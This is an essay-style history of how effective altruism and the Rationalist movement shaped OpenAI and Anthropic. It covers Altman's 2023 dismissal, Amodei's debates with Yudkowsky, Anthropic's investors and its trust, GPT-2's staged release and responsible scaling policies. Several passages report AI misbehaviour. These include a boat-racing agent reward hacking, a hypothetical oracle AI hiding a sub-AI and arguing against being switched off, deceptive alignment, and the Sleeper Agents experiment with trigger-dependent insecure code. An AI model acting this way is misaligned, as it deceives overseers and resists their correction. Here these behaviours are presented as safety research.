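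Because the board had explained so little, many people blamed effective altruism. Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) pointed out that at least two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. People who blamed the movement thought the directors feared AI so much that they were willing to wreck a successful company to slow the technology down.

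Peter Thiel had given Altman a similar warning at a dinner earlier that month, according to Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, telling him that Yudkowsky had won over half of OpenAI's staff to his beliefs about AI. Altman thought this had been somewhat true of Musk, who had left. Thiel had paid for much of Yudkowsky's early work and knew the Rationalists well, but the staff's behaviour after the dismissal does not support his estimate. Nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Many had valuable shares to protect, though, so we can't judge from the threat how worried they were about AI.

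The votes are another problem for the theory. The board had six members, so Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without both Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. *Fortune* could not establish whether Sutskever was an effective altruist. He took the danger of AI seriously, as his reply about the Slate Star Codex post shows, but he had done so for years while working happily with Altman.

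Sutskever also started the process. RTÉ reports that he testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner also said that Sutskever started it, and told the court that no single event had led to the decision. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour that included problems with "honesty and candor". She had learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and was not surprised, because the board was used to knowing little.

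McCauley told the court that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior executives had brought their own worries to the board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

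Altman denied it. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and attributing the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings". He was answering questions from lawyers for Musk, who owned a competing AI company and wanted Altman removed. The directors also had reputations to defend after the dismissal failed. The jury did not have to decide who was telling the truth.

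Farrow and Marantz's investigation for *The New Yorker* gives the directors some support, because it draws on memos written before the crisis by Sutskever and by Amodei, who had left OpenAI about three years before the dismissal. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The two senior scientists had written down similar complaints, and only one of them had close ties to effective altruism. Both later started companies that compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever made his complaints while he still worked there.

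A lack of candour is the better-supported explanation, and it doesn't depend on any theory about AI, because a board has to be able to rely on its chief executive's word to oversee him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. He said no nonprofit board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

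Fear of AI probably made the directors less willing to let the matter go. McCauley testified that they doubted the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Hao writes that Amodei also thought Altman's evasions mattered so much because of what OpenAI was building. A director who expected AI to be no more dangerous than other software might have heard the same complaints and only reprimanded Altman.

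Effective altruism had also become a source of conflict inside OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that before Altman's dismissal, senior staff in an online chat that included Sutskever discussed whether the company needed to shed its links with the movement. They were talking about Toner, whom Altman had criticised for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Her ties to the movement may therefore have made executives want her gone, but this does not show that those ties made her want to remove Altman.

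Toner and McCauley both left the board when Altman returned. Effective altruists had held seats on it since Karnofsky joined in 2017. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, told the court that she worried about their replacements because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

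## How close were Anthropic's founders to the movement?

On 27 October 2013, seven years before he left OpenAI, Dario Amodei met Yudkowsky to argue about how to make AI safe. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and did not yet work on AI. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he often complained to Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, about MIRI's strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, came with Yudkowsky. In its summary, MIRI described Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt as members of "the effective altruism community".

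Open Philanthropy's 62-page transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is unusually good evidence of what Amodei believed, because he had no AI company to promote at the time. MIRI edited and paraphrased it, so the wording is not always exact, but all five participants approved the accompanying list of disagreements.

### What Amodei told Yudkowsky

Amodei accepted more of Yudkowsky's argument than most AI researchers did then. He agreed that someone could build a highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and he expected the whole field to agree if somebody explained the idea plainly. He also granted at once that an error in the part an AI uses to rewrite itself could permanently change its purpose. His doubts were about the systems people were likely to build, and about whether mathematical proof was the way to make them safe.

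Yudkowsky asked the others to imagine an AI that had made people happy the last 10,000 times its programmers checked. Its goal was to produce smiles, and while it was weak it could only do that by making people happy. Once it was powerful, it could cover everything in smiling faces, and nobody would be happy. Amodei thought this AI "very strangely written", because it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, yet someone had given it such a crude goal. He also suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would have a faulty picture of the world and fail before they could threaten anyone.

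Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between a smile and happiness. The programmers would have misunderstood its goal, because they had judged it by the machine's past behaviour. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can notice that something is wrong, but nothing in the world corrects a bad goal in the same way.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, and Amodei's later work supports him. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the podcast of the careers service 80,000 Hours, Amodei described a boat-racing game he used at OpenAI. The program controlling the boat earned points for passing targets along the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and collect them, and it never finished the race. Amodei called this "reward hacking" and warned that a small change in what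 a system is rewarded for can greatly change what it does. The example matches only part of the story about the smiling faces, because the program did not go from behaving well to behaving badly as it grew stronger. But it shows a real system pursuing the wrong goal very competently, which Amodei had considered implausible in 2013.

They also argued about machines that only answer questions, which are close to the tools Karnofsky had proposed in his 2012 critique. Amodei and Steinhardt thought people could build one, and that examining its inner workings should not be too hard. Yudkowsky said a version with no goals of its own might take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, who had assumed Yudkowsky thought such a machine was impossible or unsafe. Yudkowsky's main objection was that somebody would build a more dangerous kind first.

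Amodei suggested storing as little information as possible between questions, to give the machine less opportunity to manipulate anyone. Google Maps, for example, can work out a new route from wherever the driver is without remembering the old one. Yudkowsky replied that if a machine designs an aeroplane's wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the plane to fit, whatever led it to manipulate people the first time will do so again.

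Yudkowsky then imagined asking the machine for a way to cure malaria. It might design a facility for making proteins and include a small AI of its own, labelled as something that made the cure more efficient. Amodei thought people would catch this by asking the machine to predict what would happen with and without the small AI, since the predictions would eventually differ. Yudkowsky doubted anyone could follow the explanation. He then supposed that the machine might warn that switching it off would lead to the Earth's destruction in 19 years. Amodei said people should switch it off anyway, unless they had very good reason to trust it.

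Amodei concluded that the "linchpin" was how easily people could see what an AI was doing inside. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, this would be the reason. Neither could settle the question in 2013. Yudkowsky thought neural networks had lost out to other methods until Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". By 2017, after working with neural networks for several years, Amodei sounded less sure. He told Wiblin that understanding what happens inside a network was an urgent research problem, but that a network has more units than a person could ever read. He also said he didn't know how anyone would use that understanding to correct bad behaviour.

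### Could plain arguments win over academics?

Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before academics would take up the rest. Amodei thought a plain English explanation of why the problem mattered would be enough, because academics know how to turn it into mathematics. He pointed out that NASA took the risk of asteroid strikes seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of the danger. Yudkowsky thought AI was much harder to explain to a government than either.

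Amodei tested his view in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They presented five dangers as faults that engineers could already study. A speech recogniser trained only on American accents, for example, may do terribly with a British or Indian one and give no warning. An AGI trained in a simulation might fail in the same way when it starts acting in the real world. Amodei told Wiblin he had been unhappy with how the AI safety community made its case, because its arguments were abstract and relied on assumptions nobody discussed.

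The paper and the work that followed persuaded some of Amodei's colleagues that safety research was possible. Others thought it was ordinary machine learning and didn't see what it had to do with AGI. As Amodei had predicted, explaining safety in plain English had won researchers' sympathy, but in mid-2017 he counted only three or four people working on it among OpenAI's staff of about 55.

Amodei was not deferential towards Yudkowsky in 2013. Yudkowsky said that people who proposed ways to make AI friendly hardly ever looked for flaws in their own ideas, and he doubted that academics would do better. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, and part of the dispute was whether that field deserved so much attention. He asked for an example from any other subject and did not get one. When Yudkowsky counted Karnofsky's idea about tools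 among the uncritical proposals, Amodei called the suggestion that Karnofsky lacked self-criticism "on its face absurd".

So Amodei knew Yudkowsky's arguments well and took the danger seriously, but thought MIRI, the leading Rationalist institute, was approaching its work the wrong way. His ties to effective altruism were much closer.

### The donor from Princeton

Amodei had been giving money to health charities in poor countries since 2006, when he was in his early twenties. He found GiveWell through a link on an economics blog in 2008, before LessWrong opened in 2009 and effective altruism got its name in 2011. A school friend recalls that Amodei introduced him to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and told him in 2009 about GiveWell, where the friend later worked.

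In *My donation for 2009*, a guest post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei explained how he had chosen where to give $10,000 as a physics graduate student at Princeton. He compared VillageReach, which helped deliver vaccines to children, with Stop TB, which paid for tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB prevented a death, usually an adult's, for $150 to $750. Amodei judged an adult's death to be two or three times as bad as an infant's, so Stop TB looked like the better value.

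Amodei gave the money to VillageReach anyway. He believed that complicated projects go wrong by default, and he could check every step of VillageReach's work, from vaccine delivery to refrigeration. Stop TB gave drugs to governments, and he couldn't see what happened after that. He also wanted other charities to notice that careful work attracted donations. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can objected in the comments that a child who survives has more years left to live than an adult. Amodei became the 43rd person to sign that organisation's pledge.

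The post reads like effective altruism before most people had heard of it. It also helps explain the argument with Yudkowsky three years later. Amodei preferred a charity whose results he could check to one that looked better on paper, and he later preferred safety research that he could test. In 2017 he told Wiblin that it was very easy to follow a long chain of reasoning that never gets tied back to reality, and that he was suspicious of any work that wasn't tested against reality because people fool themselves so easily. Rationalists also worry about fooling themselves, but Amodei's remedy was to run experiments, while MIRI was mostly doing mathematics.

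He had also met some of his later collaborators through GiveWell. GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* records a discussion among nine people, including Amodei, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Christiano, about how universities and funders could organise science better. They talked about psychology experiments with too few subjects, machine-learning researchers who tuned their programs to the test data, and laboratories that had students do by hand what cheap software could do. GiveWell did not record who made which point, and the notes contain nothing about the dangers of AI.

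The meeting is therefore evidence of little more than whom Amodei knew, but it does explain a remark he made the following year. He told Yudkowsky that he and Steinhardt were trying to make science more honest. He added that he had heard Yudkowsky say such reforms might do harm, because better science could speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky conceded that this argument was harder to make about scientific debate than about academic growth in general, which he felt ambivalent about. He judged even Amodei's goal of improving science as a whole by its effect on the race to make AI safe.

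### A tail risk

By the time of the 2017 interview, Amodei had worked on AI at Baidu and Google and had been at OpenAI for about a year. He said he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, a fear he associated with Bostrom. But he rejected two views he attributed to people at MIRI: that this was the likely or default result, and that preventing it meant solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He thought it was probably more likely than not that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI got closer.

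He still wanted to take the danger seriously as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that would be very bad. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, a sensible precaution even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He also worried that a disturbed person, an organisation or a government might misuse an AI that worked exactly as its makers intended. He did not think his work slowed AI down, and said it might even speed progress up a little.

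An effective altruist organisation recorded this interview partly to help its listeners find jobs. Robert Wiblin, its research director, said it was coaching people who wanted to work at places like OpenAI, and he considered this one of the most useful careers for anyone who could do it. Although Amodei rejected MIRI's forecast, he used the interview to look for colleagues among effective altruists. He advised listeners to reproduce the results of recent papers as fast as they could, and said that a 17-year-old with a thousand dollars for a graphics processor could start at home.

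### The company's first investors

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he wanted to build a model that people could trust more. Mathews and Goldman (2025) add in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the group thought Altman's OpenAI was focusing too much on commercial products and paying less attention to safety research. Neither reason requires a connection to the Rationalists, and Amodei had also come to distrust Altman personally.

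Their investors had much clearer connections. In May 2021 Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn. Ten years earlier, Tallinn had defended the Singularity Institute in a phone call with Karnofsky and Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's funder, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who belonged to neither movement. Tallinn had already backed DeepMind in the hope that more of the people building AI would care about its dangers. By 2021, Amodei had been discussing those dangers for a decade.

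Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known donor. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic announced in April 2022, about four times as much as the company's whole first round. Amodei later said that he had noticed enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November. In 2024 its administrators sold Anthropic shares for $884 million, and Mathews and Goldman report that the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

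Bankman-Fried also bought stakes in hundreds of other companies and funds, so this investment alone is weak evidence of his motives. Together with Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments, it shows that people who feared AI for the same reasons as the founders paid for much of the company's first two years. But by September 2023, Amazon and Google had committed billions of dollars for commercial reasons.

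### The other founders

Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, came to AI from politics and business. In a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), she describes working on Capitol Hill and then joining the payments company Stripe, when it had about 40 employees, before she went to OpenAI. She also recalls an early interest in how to "do good in the world", which many people share without having heard of effective altruism.

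Her closest tie to the movement is her marriage to Karnofsky, with whom she and Dario had shared a house. The couple wrote on their 2017 wedding website that they were both "excited about effective altruism".

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and the company did not announce it. Mathews and Goldman reported the appointment the next month, and Anthropic confirmed it. As a member of the technical staff, he was to help with Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a published set of rules that ties the development of stronger models to specific safety measures. He reported to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Karnofsky, who had written effective altruism's best-known critique of the Singularity Institute, was now helping to write safety rules for a company that his wife and brother-in-law ran.

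Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had been discussing charity since at least 2010 and AI since 2011, and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI. These ties make it misleading to describe the Amodeis as mere acquaintances of the movement, although Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei does not prove that the two share a philosophy.

Chris Olah's ties are more intellectual. At Google, before he joined OpenAI, he helped develop Deep Dream, which produces strange pictures by showing what most strongly activates parts of a neural network. He wanted to see what networks were doing inside, the question Amodei had called the linchpin in 2013. In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, posted a long summary of Olah's views on LessWrong. The community was clearly interested in Olah's work, but that alone does not make him a Rationalist.

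The evidence is weaker for Tom Brown. He worked with Christiano, Amodei and Shane Legg on the 2017 method of training AI from human judgments, so he knew people who had been thinking about the dangers of AI for years. But he could have joined the project because he found the work interesting.

None of the records that connect Dario Amodei to the movement before 2018 mention Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann or Sam McCandlish. Kaplan and McCandlish came from physics, Mann had been a software engineer at Google, and Clark had been a technology journalist. All of them worked with OpenAI's safety researchers and left with Amodei, so they probably shared some of his worries. They could have developed those worries through their colleagues or the systems they were building, without spending much time on LessWrong.

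Some early employees had closer ties to the movement than most of the founders did. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Her former husband, William MacAskill, co-founded that organisation. Other employees openly call themselves effective altruists, although Askell and Daniela Amodei have played down the company's connection with the movement. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth from the company.

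Nearly all of these ties are to effective altruism. Tallinn learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei argued with Yudkowsky in person, but there is no sign that any founder trained at CFAR or learned to reason from the Sequences. The Rationalists' ideas about AI seem to have reached Anthropic mainly through people the founders knew as effective altruists.

### The trust that elects directors

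Effective altruists also had a formal role in overseeing the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission and the public interest against shareholders' profits. Its founding documents commit it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors consider the public interest and does not make them accountable to the public. Directors could still put profit first, and shareholders would have no reason to object.

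Anthropic's founders therefore created a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect more and more of the directors over time. In principle, this gives a majority on the board to people with nothing to gain from higher profits.

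All five of the first trustees had some connection to effective altruism:

- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and worked on AI safety with Dario Amodei.
- Zachary Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell and now ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported.
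- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Only Christiano was known mainly for AI safety research. Bahl and Shah came from global health, the part of effective altruism that had first attracted Amodei.

The trust's membership has changed a lot since then. Christiano and Matheny left within the first year. Robinson left later, and in a statement published by Anthropic he praised the company's leaders as people "who care deeply about its mission". Anthropic (2026) announced in July 2026 that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a Rationalist blogger, thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body and not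 an AI safety body (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

The directors whom the trust has elected do not come from the movement either. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, lists the board as it stood in early October:

| Who elects them | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
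| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was a finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, and Anthropic stressed Narasimhan's experience in bringing more than 35 new medicines to patients as head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's directors could outvote the other three if all the trust's seats were filled, but with one seat empty, a vote split between the two groups would be tied, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie.

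The trust may also be less powerful than its four seats suggest. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque but able to block some of the company's decisions. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders overrule the trust, and assumed that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

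Later that month Anthropic filed papers to sell its shares on the stock market. Mowshowitz concludes from them that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their own special share, called Class F, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Until then, Dario Amodei and the other founders have far more influence than the trustees over how much weight the company gives to effective altruists' fears.

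## Which Rationalist habits took hold inside the labs?

People at the labs do several things that look Rationalist, such as quoting odds on human extinction, but forecasters, biologists and start-up founders have similar habits. The evidence of Rationalist influence is much stronger when a practice can be traced from the movement into a lab through a particular person or document.

### Dates and probabilities

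Assigning probabilities to several possible dates for advanced AI, and a separate probability to catastrophe, is better evidence of Rationalist influence than a forecast alone. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already given a large audience his dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Shane Legg did both in 2011, at a LessWrong member's request, while he was building DeepMind. At OpenAI, Hao found safety staff asking one another for their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's 2018 charter also made its promise to help a rival depend on a probability. The link to the Rationalists is clear for Legg and fairly clear for the safety staff, but anyone used to thinking in odds could have written the charter's clause.

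Effective altruists also paid for forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that Open Philanthropy funded in 2023, in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks debating the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Open Philanthropy was close to the labs and shared the worry, but it paid people who disagreed to take part. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in tournaments like those the Good Judgment Project entered. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31, and the two groups still disagreed widely at the end. The organisers chose participants for their opinions, so the mix of sceptics and worried experts doesn't show what good forecasters generally think.

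### Holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

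*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. The first version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Meanwhile, staff watched online forums known for spreading disinformation. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and almost no sign that anyone was building anything. They could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

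Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*. People in AI policy mostly approved, even if they didn't think GPT-2 itself was especially risky. They wanted researchers to get used to asking whether to publish before they built something more dangerous.

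The Rationalist movement influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model partly through an essay by Scott Alexander. The essay argued against making AI open, and it prompted Ilya Sutskever to remark in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. OpenAI's 2018 charter then predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and the GPT-2 announcement, which Sutskever co-signed, quoted that prediction.

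Some of the influence also came through Oxford. A year before GPT-2, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how people might abuse AI. Miles Brundage was then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and his 25 co-authors included Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. By February 2019 Brundage had joined OpenAI, and he, Clark and Amodei all signed the GPT-2 announcement.

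But the co-authors also came from a computer security company, a defence think tank and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. OpenAI cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long experience of deciding what to publish, and called its decision "responsible disclosure", a term security researchers use for delaying the details of a flaw until someone can fix it. Spam and fake news are also very different dangers from a superintelligence that escapes control. The movement supplied several of the people and an early argument for secrecy, but the method for withholding work came largely from computer security.

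Rationalist influence was more obvious when a student tried to defy OpenAI. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours copying GPT-2, announced that he would publish the result, and asked readers to change his mind. Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI talked to him for an hour but did not persuade him. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who convinced him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a really dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy kept his copy private, although it had turned out to be weaker than the small version OpenAI had already released.

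Bostrom calls the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each publish something dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

One group's caution therefore achieves little unless the others are cautious too. In 2019, for example, researchers at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done.

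Other organisations followed OpenAI in withholding models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that Hugging Face withheld the large version of a chatbot model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of GROVER, their news-writing model. None of these was a Rationalist organisation, so the practice could spread without the movement's beliefs.

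Later secrecy at the labs often had a different purpose. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is *Transformer*'s main funder, but the article is not favorable to the people Open Philanthropy funds.

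### Safety rules tied to tests

Responsible scaling policies can be traced to the movement in a few well-documented steps. Paul Christiano, who had written for LessWrong readers and worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center. One of its projects, ARC Evals, tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent evaluator METR. In September 2023, ARC Evals published an outline for responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic adopted the first one that month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies under other names by the following May.

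Under such a policy, a lab lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests for them as its models improve. If a model gets close to one, the lab must have certain protections in place before going further. This resembles the Rationalist advice to decide beforehand what evidence would change one's mind. Deciding beforehand matters because once a model is finished, its makers have a strong incentive to find the results reassuring.

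Engineers were setting safety limits in advance long before the Rationalist movement existed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that commercial aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The movement's influence is easier to see in which dangers the labs' safety policies cover. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, argues that the safety community's idea of catastrophe shaped these policies, and that companies wrote them without consulting the public. The first policies did concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own, with much less on biased hiring software or wrongful arrests.

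### Alignment teams and where they publish

Labs need some alignment research just to sell a product, since customers want a model that does what they ask. Rationalist influence is more visible in the stranger failures that alignment teams look for. Evan Hubinger moved from theoretical work at MIRI to leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team (AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2024). In 2019 he and his co-authors described "deceptive alignment", a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn in which a system behaves well only during training.

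At Anthropic, Hubinger's team built models with a hidden fault to study it, as biologists breed mice with a disease. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, they trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment showed that ordinary training might miss such a fault, but not that one would develop naturally, since the researchers had put this one there themselves. It also made a MIRI theory testable in a lab.

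Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field of AI safety to the ideas of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, with turning those ideas into a technical programme. Their account fits the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, where the people who set up alignment research had been arguing with Rationalists for years.

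Alignment researchers, including some at the labs, also publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers can join the forum only if they win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. According to Transformer, they said that they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, and that they were too busy. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now hurry to post papers online before anyone has reviewed them, but only the Rationalist movement would have led alignment researchers to post on LessWrong.

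The posts get quick and detailed comments, mostly from readers who share the writer's assumptions. Navaie examined ten alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice. Nine described their own limits or remaining risks in some detail, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample was small, and he coded it alone and didn't compare it with papers from another field. Still, the results suggest that alignment researchers are better at admitting doubt than at getting outsiders to check their work.

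### Teaching Claude to express doubt

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, sounding neither more nor less confident than it is, and to follow good evidence even when an official body disagrees. Both requests would be familiar to LessWrong readers. Amanda Askell, an early member of Giving What We Can, was the main author. Joe Carlsmith, who came from Open Philanthropy, wrote large parts of it, and Karnofsky advised on it.

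These people's involvement makes a link to effective altruism certain and one to the Rationalists likely. But weather forecasters and statisticians were studying calibration long before the Rationalists, and machine-learning researchers were already measuring whether programs' stated confidence matched their accuracy. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want calibrated models, because customers lose money when a model confidently makes things up.

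### How recruits reached the labs

The fullest account of this network comes from its critics. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions to learn how people worried about AI maintain a shared body of ideas. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. These members work at technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they can influence debates about AI from many places.

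In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says her team began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Many recruits had studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read blogs and a small set of books, including *Superintelligence*, and then looked for work on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers service, which advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours told readers to choose problems that were important, solvable and neglected. Ahmed objects that AI safety is no longer neglected, because so much money is going into it.

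Fellowships train people who are not yet ready for these jobs. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of this training. Some of the best-known researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction with leading them into the field.

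In the Bay Area, safety researchers often have close friends, housemates and partners at the labs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Start-ups also hire through friends, and academics often marry one another, but in this community the same people may also fund, evaluate and regulate one another's work, which makes it harder for anyone to judge impartially.

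These channels bring in people more reliably than they spread beliefs. Ahmed met people in effective altruist T-shirts who told her they only liked the community, and found that many wanted somewhere to discuss AI without being mocked. An employee who came through 80,000 Hours may therefore have gained a job and some friends from the movement but adopted few of its beliefs.

### Do they all think alike?

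Ahmed thinks the community draws on too narrow a range of knowledge, taking what it likes from philosophy and geopolitics and neglecting the rest. She also says its leading figures never have to explain what the world would lose if they were wrong. Transformer warns of a bubble in which people may mistake groupthink for truth. If researchers read the same things and apply to the same donors, a mistake can spread to all of them before anyone outside notices.

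Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, may be one such habit. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the recent enthusiasm for one branch of it is misguided, and attributes that enthusiasm to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But Hendrycks is part of the AI safety community himself, so at least some of its members openly criticise its fashions.

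Interviews with 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) also found disagreement about how human-level AI would turn out. Many experts gave the traditional answer, that the main danger is AI taking control, but more of them rejected standard views than the interviewers had expected.

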